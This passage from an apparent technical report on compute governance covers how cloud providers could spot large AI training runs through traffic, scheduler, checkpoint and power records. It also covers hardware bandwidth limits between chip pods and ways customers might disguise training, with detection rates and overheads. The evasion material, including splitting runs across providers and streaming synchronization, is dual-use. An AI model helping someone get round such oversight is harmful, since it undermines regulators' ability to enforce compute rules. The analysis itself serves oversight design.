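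Google's 2026 results are more favourable, at least for eight groups. A 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly worse than its synchronously trained counterpart after 26 billion tokens (54.4% against 55.1% on text) but slightly better after 1.3 trillion (64.9% against 64.5%). The differences are small enough to be noise, and the groups synchronized every 24 steps, much more often than in the original DiLoCo. The penalty for eight groups may well shrink in longer runs, but nobody seems to have shown this for a 70-billion-parameter model.

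In Epoch AI's survey of December 2025, the largest pretraining runs over the internet were INTELLECT-1, Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience, and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research. They used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The top of that range is a third of the compute of the reference run and about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of the time. The 72-billion-parameter Covenant72B was still in training.

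Compute used in these projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up with the frontier this decade. It expects gathering enough chips to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. A company that already rents thousands of accelerators from several clouds has the chips, so the result from four regions is the better guide to what it could do.

### What a provider can still see

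The accelerators within each group still train synchronously, so the provider sees dense bursts of gradient traffic among 256 accelerators. Anyone looking only for jobs with thousands of accelerators would miss the run, but a provider that hosts several groups can look for links between them.

The most direct link between the groups is the traffic they exchange. In plain DiLoCo, all groups exchange data at the same time, at fixed intervals, and a few hours of flow records would show the same partners each time. With streaming, the exchange is steady and continues for weeks. Unlike the weight copies in reinforcement learning, this traffic is equal in both directions, and every group is training.

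A provider can also link the groups by their start times. Plain DiLoCo requires every group to take part in every exchange, so the scheduler's log would probably show eight jobs of equal size that start together, stop together and run at the same speed.

Checkpoints are more revealing, because each group has its own optimizer averages to save. In the Decoupled DiLoCo system, the syncer puts a checkpoint marker in its messages, and each group saves its state when the marker arrives. The reference run would therefore write eight 840 GB checkpoints within a short time, plus a smaller one from the syncer. Eight unrelated customers would be unlikely to do that repeatedly.

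The asynchronous version weakens some of this evidence. A hardware failure stops only one group, as in elastic training, and groups can join late. One set of simulations ran four groups all the time and added up to twelve more in a daily cycle that imitated spare capacity. Such a run might have a daily rhythm, which otherwise suggests serving. But a group that joins or recovers after a long absence first needs a copy of the weights and optimizer averages from another group. For the reference run, a provider could look for this one-way transfer of about 840 GB.

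If the customer puts each group with a different provider, no provider sees the whole pattern. Each would host a 256-GPU job that uses about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP over the month, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and exchanges around 4 Gb/s with machines elsewhere. The whole reference cluster would send roughly that much to users if it served a model, so a provider can't tell much from the volume alone. But the group would exchange data with a handful of fixed partners, whereas a serving cluster has many users. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to exchange little data with outside networks, which isn't true of a distributed run.

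### Full synchronization over long distances

Large companies with fast enough links between sites can train across several of them without giving up synchronization. One reason to use several sites is the amount of electricity that training needs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites projections of 10-gigawatt training clusters by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant produces. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across multiple data centers.

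If the reference run were split between two sites and exchanged gradients at every step, each site would have to send the other 140 GB every 5 seconds. Sixteen 100 Gb/s optical links could do this in 0.7 seconds, the same time the gradient burst took in the original run.

*MatchRDMA* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated links of this kind over distances of up to 1,000 km. An RDMA sender waits for the receiver to confirm earlier data before it sends much more. A round trip on a 1,000 km link takes 10 milliseconds, during which a 100 Gb/s link could carry 125 MB, so a sender that pauses too early leaves the link mostly empty. In the paper's system, equipment near the sender confirms the data early, at a pace the far end can accept. In simulation this raised throughput by up to 20 times. The paper also cites a field trial that trained a language model across data centers over 120 km of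 800 Gb/s optical fibre.

Whoever runs the links can easily recognize such a job. Its five-second traffic rhythm is as clear on the long-distance connection as inside the data center, and dedicated optical capacity on this scale leaves evidence in the form of contracts and equipment. A cloud provider would have to supply the connection or at least agree to it, whereas links of 2 to 5 Gb/s are ordinary.

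### Limiting bandwidth between pods

Low-communication training is also the main threat to a proposal that would make the difference between training and inference physical. The previous section mentioned that Scher and Thiergart want to limit the bandwidth between small groups of chips, or pods. Their argument starts from how much data each kind of work has to move. They take Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters and pods of 128 H100s, the size Meta used for one replica:

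- In synchronous training, each pod sends and receives about 810 GB of gradients per 6.2-second step, or 131 GB/s in each direction.
- In inference, a pod reads about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Scher and Thiergart then assume that a developer tries to get around a bandwidth limit by synchronizing 100 times less often and compressing each exchange 100 times, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They suggest a limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction, which would make even this training about 100 times slower but still allow inference.

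With a limit this low, loading the 405-billion-parameter model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the proposal includes a physical switch that opens a fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras would watch the equipment, and metal enclosures could block hidden radio links. Splitting the model's layers across pods, so that activations cross the slow connection instead of gradients, wouldn't help a cheater much. By the proposal's calculation, this method would process only about 1,250 tokens a second even with 100-fold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's run.

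Pretraining experiments haven't yet reached the 10,000-fold reduction in communication that Scher and Thiergart allow for. The 100-fold compression was achieved in fine-tuning, and results in Google's pretraining tests got much worse below four bits. In that respect, the proposed limit is stricter than it needs to be today.

The intended slowdown is also smaller for smaller models. Suppose the reference run uses 16 pods of 128 chips, synchronizes every 100 steps and compresses its 140 GB of changes to 1.4 GB. At 125 KB/s, each exchange takes about 3.1 hours, while the 100 steps take 500 seconds. The run would be about 22 times slower rather than 100 times, and would last 22 months instead of 30 days. If it synchronized only every 500 steps, it would take about four and a half months, which a determined developer might accept. Nobody has trained a 70-billion-parameter model that way, though,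 and the loss of quality could be serious.

The limit also constrains inference. Serving systems that send KV caches between servers would have to keep prefill and decode inside one pod, since the 2.6 GB cache from an 8,000-token prompt would take almost six hours to cross the limit. The 144-GPU decode unit described for DeepSeek's model wouldn't fit in a 128-chip pod. Inference has also become faster. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that a 72-GPU system serving DeepSeek-R1 might need about 1.4 MB/s, more than ten times the proposed limit. They suggest a limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s, adjusted to the customer's work. Faster chips also speed up training, so faster inference doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between training and inference.

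Scher and Thiergart think better distributed training methods are unlikely to fully close the gap between gradient and token traffic, but expect that the limits might have to change over time. The closest later work on this question is a study Scher supervised, in which Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two servers with two A100s each. They used ZeRO-3 first and then DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps (H = 500), which cut traffic between the servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the DiLoCo run because each synchronization sent 150 to 200 MB/s, well above the alarm threshold of 1 MB/s. Text inference averaged about 10 KB/s.

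That test is a reasonable first result against the simplest form of DiLoCo, but a streaming version would have had no such spikes. At the baseline's 2 GB/s, 10 TB takes about 5,000 seconds. If the DiLoCo run took as long and spread its 100 GB evenly, it would average 20 MB/s, still 20 times the threshold. If the original exchange used 16-bit values, switching to 4-bit values would cut the average to about 5 MB/s, and synchronizing less often would lower it further. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list better distributed training among the threats to the mechanism, along with reinforcement learning and LoRA. They also note that their monitor is trivial to fool because it runs on the monitored party's own machines.

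Hardware limiters would remove that weakness. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in under two years. A separate paper, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, estimates that governments could securely install limiters as slow as 100 Kb/s with one year's notice. That is a tenth of Scher and Thiergart's limit and would lengthen the 22-month run to about 18 years. At 17 bits per token, it would also limit each pod to about 5,900 tokens a second, less than the 10,000 assumed earlier for a single eight-GPU server.

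## How well detectors work, and what disguise costs

Without a bandwidth limit, a provider has to tell training from inference by their signatures, and it will sometimes be wrong. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms, and that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Three later studies address these gaps, using chip readings or power measurements. The closest test on network traffic, from 2025, did not include AI training.

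### A classifier for network flows

Popeanga (2025), in *Application identification in data centres*, recorded the network traffic of three programs from an open-source benchmark suite. DjangoBench imitates a website backed by a database, FeedSim imitates a recommender system that ranks items, and TaoBench imitates a key-value store, which looks up data by a short name. For every TCP connection, the software computed 203 features, such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets. Three standard types of classifier, trained on part of the data, each identified the program correctly for every remaining connection.

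The task was easy because the programs were very different. Two of the features, one for packet size and one for gaps, would have sorted most flows correctly, and Popeanga asks whether the task needed machine learning at all. DjangoBench also produced 90% of the flows, so a classifier that always answered "DjangoBench" would have been 90% accurate.

A harder test in the same thesis, telling whether FeedSim was handling 5, 8 or 10 requests per second, better reflects what a cloud provider faces. The three classifiers scored between 52% and 83%, and a neural network reached 95%. But the network read the first 800 bytes of each connection, including the data inside the packets, which a provider ordinarily doesn't inspect.

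Pretraining, fine-tuning and bulk inference can run on the same machines with similar software, so distinguishing them is probably more like distinguishing FeedSim's load levels than identifying three unrelated programs. Large AI jobs also use RDMA, so the features that describe TCP would not apply to them.

### Readings from the chips

Rahman and Tajdari ran the largest of these tests. Their 1,404 runs covered nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work such as simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The software turned each 30-second window of readings into 166 features. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then classified the window as training or not.

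The version meant for use has one forest to decide whether the work is AI and another to decide whether it is training. The training forest uses only changes in power and memory use over time, not their absolute levels. A separate experiment supports this choice. Of 286 ways to run inference on an H100, 35% had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training, so a single measurement of chip activity would often fail to distinguish them.

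The detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other windows as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the detector's training data, it still classified over 99% of the data from that GPU model correctly.

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% as a baseline without disguise, but it covers 1,396 runs and only 983 runs in the collection were undisguised, so it must include many disguised runs. They also report 100% accuracy on undisguised runs for every GPU model. None of the inference was disguised, so this is hard to reconcile with a 3.06% false-alarm rate unless one figure counts whole runs and the other counts windows.

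The largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, so the study included no jobs that spanned several servers. The researchers write that the detector learned to recognize the NVLink traffic of training with a model's weights split across GPUs, but none of its nine readings measures NVLink, so it could have detected only side effects such as changes in power. The study also left out inference services with many simultaneous users, which are the most common reason to rent a large inference cluster.

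The results also depend on the customer not tampering with the readings. The study assumes that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the operating system or hardware beneath them, which fits a virtualized server but not a bare-metal rental.

### Power draw of one chip

A power meter doesn't depend on software in the server. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings cover 17 openly available language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The detector sorted 97% of recordings correctly into training, inference and other work, even for models that weren't in its training data. Labeling every recording "training" would have been correct 55% of the time.

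The detector still reached 95% with 256 times fewer readings. But that is about 38,000 readings a second, far more than a provider's ordinary power monitoring collects.

The inference recordings contain only prompt processing, without the token-by-token generation that takes up most of the time in many services. Prompt processing resembles a training step more than generation does, so a detector that can separate it from training may separate generation more easily. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this, and they used only one chip.

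### Power draw of a whole facility

Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect a large training run from the power supply of an entire data center. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated several. In each, 90% of the AI power went either to one large training run or to inference, and small training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest.

Their detector looks for the rise and fall in power that comes with each training step. In a real run this rhythm wanders, because one slow component can lengthen every step for minutes or hours. The detector therefore has to follow it:

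1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the middle value for that frame.
3. It searches for the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping far from one frame to the next.

The score of a path is

V = (S − J) / n

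where S is the sum of the (logarithmic) strengths along the path, J is the total number of frequency steps it jumps, and n is the number of frames. The detector takes the best path and raises an alarm if V exceeds a threshold, which was about 0.91 in the simulations.

The detector found at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. The better of two simpler tests that look for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm varied moderately.

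These figures depend on how accurate the simulation is. The training part follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and did not check it against recorded power. The 1% false-alarm rate comes from two false alarms in 200 simulated windows, so the true rate could plausibly be two or three times as high.

### One rhythm on two instruments

The network cards are busiest during the gradient exchange, when the accelerators draw less power. In the reference run, a switch counter would show traffic rising every 5 seconds, and a power meter would show power falling at the same time.

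They also share a weakness. A reading that averages over τ seconds keeps only

|sin(π × f × τ) / (π × f × τ)|

of a swing that repeats f times a second. The formula applies to a byte counter as well, because the difference between two readings gives the average rate over the interval. For the reference run, f is 0.2. A one-second reading keeps 94% of the swing, while a 60-second reading keeps none because it covers exactly 12 steps. If a run took one step per second, even a one-second reading would erase the rhythm.

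In the simulations, detection required at least two readings a second, each averaging over no more than half a second. To find one-second steps in its port counters, a provider would probably need to read them about that often, and ordinary network monitoring is much slower. The reference run's rhythm is also below the detector's lowest frequency of 0.3 cycles a second. The detector might still catch its weaker harmonics at 0.4 or 0.6 cycles a second, and a provider could search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

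A single chip barely shows this rhythm, because it never waits for other chips. Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of only a few watts on an A100 that drew about 370 watts. The one-chip detector relies mostly on the drop in power during the weight update instead.

None of these four studies tested a detector on network or scheduler records from a cluster. The Huawei Cloud system that reconstructs training jobs from switch traffic did run at cluster scale, but its accuracy tests used only jobs already known to be training, so they can't measure how often it would mistake inference for training.

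### A periodic schedule is not proof of training

Kimpson and colleagues stress that their detector finds a periodic schedule, not training itself. To test this, they built three classifiers that told simulated training from simulated inference perfectly, then gave them five loads that train nothing:

- a program that performs every part of the training step but discards the new weights
- a program that computes gradients and never uses them
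- a non-AI program that alternates between busy and quiet phases
- the cycle of a chip's own power-management system
- an inference service whose requests arrive at regular intervals

Each classifier labelled all five as training in at least 97% of recordings. A better classifier would not help, because power readings do not reveal whether the weights change, and any detector that relies on them must give the same answer for two jobs with the same power record.

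Two of these loads could easily occur in an honest facility. The A100's power management cycled 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever its load varied, which is within the range the detector searches. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that each facility could keep a list of these rhythms, as gravitational-wave observatories do for interference from their own equipment.

The detector may also miss training that lacks a steady schedule. The same three classifiers detected between 47% and 100% of recordings of an asynchronous run with an unsteady rhythm. Some low-communication methods would produce a similar run.

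### From windows to whole jobs

The published false-alarm rates apply to short windows, but a provider has to judge jobs that last for days. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a rate of 3.06%, an ordinary inference job would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. If one alarm were enough to flag a job, the provider would flag almost every customer.

A provider could instead flag a job only if most of its windows look like training. That works if the errors are scattered at random, but not if an unusual inference job looks like training in every window.

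Kimpson and colleagues use a more careful rule. For each window, they calculate p, the share of ordinary windows that score at least as high, and convert it into

e = 1 / (2 × √p)

The detector gives each window an e value that rises with the window's score. It multiplies these values together as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Ordinary windows have an average e of 1, so their product rarely grows large. A typical window has an e of about 0.7, which lowers the product. A window that scores higher than 99% of ordinary ones has an e of 5, and five such windows in a row would give 3,125 and trigger the alarm.

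In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this rule raised three false alarms. Its guarantee assumes that errors in different windows are independent, which may not be true in a real data center, where the same equipment runs for weeks.

### What disguise costs

All three training detectors also faced runs that someone had altered to avoid detection. The table shows the most successful disguise in each study.

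| Study | Detection of the hardest disguise | Price of disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 43% | Left to future work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 28–69% of throughput, across four disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of day-long runs | 93% more compute |

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise in five rounds and retrained the detector after each round. The detector caught every disguise it had trained on and an average of 92% of runs from families it had not seen. It caught 43% of runs from the hardest family, which came from a round in which the person hiding the training could study the detector's inner workings. Before retraining, runs from that round escaped detection up to 94% of the time, so a provider has good reason to keep its detector secret.

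The detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several GPUs. This is encouraging because a run large enough for a compute threshold needs thousands of GPUs. But the result covers only four families on machines with up to eight GPUs.

The added rule in the one-chip power study checks for the brief drop in power during a weight update. It raised detection of the hardest disguise to detect, a form of LoRA fine-tuning, to at least 98%. The researchers tuned the rule to cause no extra false alarms on their own recordings, but it caused some when they tuned it on part of the data and tested it on the rest.

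In the facility study, detection stayed at 95% or higher in 43 of 46 combinations of disguise and strength. Two disguises did much better than the others. One hid 55% of five-minute windows and needed 267% more compute to train a small model to the same quality. The other hid 73% and needed only 93% more, or 81% after the researchers tuned its settings. Since the second disguise hid more and needed less compute, 93% is a better guide than 267% to the extra compute a competent customer would use. Even then, the rule for whole days caught 87% of the disguised runs.

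These overheads make other records more useful. Losing 28% of throughput would stretch a 30-day job to 42 days, and losing 69% would stretch it to 98. With 93% more compute, the reference run would take 58 days on the same machines. A customer who hides from a detailed detector would therefore rent more hardware or keep it longer. The increase would appear in the billing record, which is the hardest record for customers to change.

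The estimates of how much overhead disguise adds come from very small experiments. Kimpson and colleagues trained a model of 30 million parameters on one A100, and Gargiulo and Kulp measured throughput on one H200. Neither group claims to have found the disguise with the least overhead, so a large developer with more time and money might find one with less.

### False alarms among many jobs

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the jobs it looks for are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, ten of which are training runs covered by a reporting rule. If the detector wrongly flags 3.06% of the others, the number of false alarms is

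9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306.

If the detector also finds all ten covered runs, only one alarm in 32 is correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97% of alarms were correct, but only because slightly more than half of the windows came from training.

A size filter changes this, because the allocation record alone can clear the jobs that are too small to reach the threshold. If that leaves 50 jobs, including all ten covered runs, the detector has only 40 other jobs to get wrong:

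40 × 0.0306 ≈ 1.2.

About nine alarms in ten would then be correct.

If the provider applies both the detector and the size filter before it acts, the final list is the same in either order. But if the detector goes first, the provider must collect detailed readings from all 10,000 jobs, and staff might start to question the 306 wrongly flagged customers before anyone checks the size of their jobs. If the size filter goes first, the provider examines only 50 jobs closely.

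The filter has to err on the side of keeping jobs, because the detector can't catch a run that the filter removes. A customer could split one run into several jobs that each fall below the limit, so the provider should add up all the machines a customer holds.

The estimate of one false alarm is also optimistic. The 3.06% comes from jobs on at most eight GPUs. The inference jobs that pass a size filter are the ones that most resemble training, such as large mixture-of-experts models running across many servers. If the detector misclassified a fifth of them, it would raise eight false alarms instead of one.

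### Combining independent evidence

A provider can combine a detector's result with what it already knows. The rule for updating the odds that a job is covered is

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

For the chip-reading detector, the ratio is 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32. Among all 10,000 jobs, the odds start at about 1 to 1,000 and rise only to about 1 to 31 after an alarm. Among the 50 large jobs, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to about 8 to 1.

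A second detector multiplies the odds again only if its errors are independent of the first detector's. The facility power detector has a ratio of about 96. If the two detectors' errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only about three of the 9,990 other jobs. But both respond to changes in power, so a harmless job with a regular rhythm might trigger both. If the chip-reading detector also flagged every job that the power detector wrongly flagged, the pair would raise about 100 false alarms, as many as the power detector alone.

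The best additional evidence therefore comes from records whose errors have different causes. None of the studies tested such combinations of evidence, but the earlier comparisons of traffic and storage suggest which records could clear a job that a rhythm detector flagged.

| Harmless job with a training-like rhythm | Record that could clear it |
|---|---|
| Inference with regularly timed requests | Steady traffic to users, and no large checkpoints |
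| A scientific simulation | Traffic mainly between neighbouring machines, without a gradient exchange across the whole job |
| A chip's power-management cycle | Network ports that show no matching rhythm |
| Small fine-tuning jobs | Few machines for a short time |

A second source of data can reveal what the first one misses. For example, Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the GPU's own power reading with the power drawn at the wall socket. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work but 180–230 W during several kinds of disguised training, a difference the GPU's readings couldn't show.

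Customer declarations are another kind of evidence, because the provider can compare them with its records. For example, it can check whether a declared inference service has users, or whether a declared fine-tuning job ends within days.

Declarations also remove the honest cases from the search. If nine of the ten covered runs are declared as training, the detector has to find one undeclared run among the remaining 41 large jobs. It would still raise about one false alarm, so an alarm would be correct less than half the time, but the provider would have only about two to investigate.

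### What a false report costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. Asking the customer about the job does little harm if the customer can answer without revealing much, but some developers treat details such as batch size and model architecture as trade secrets.

Restricting a customer's access is far more expensive. Pausing the reference cluster for a day would leave 49,152 GPU-hours unused, worth about $98,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes the cost to the customer of delayed work. If the cluster were serving users, they would lose the service too.

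A mistaken report to a regulator can do lasting harm, because the customer may face an investigation and have to disclose confidential plans to prove it broke no rules. The provider could also lose a large customer.

For this reason, a provider and a regulator would want to set the same detector differently. Rahman and Tajdari's software estimates the probability that a window is training, and its operator chooses the probability at which it raises an alarm. They expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, and a cloud provider to set a higher threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers. If a law requires providers to report but lets them choose the threshold, they will have a commercial reason to choose one that rarely raises an alarm.
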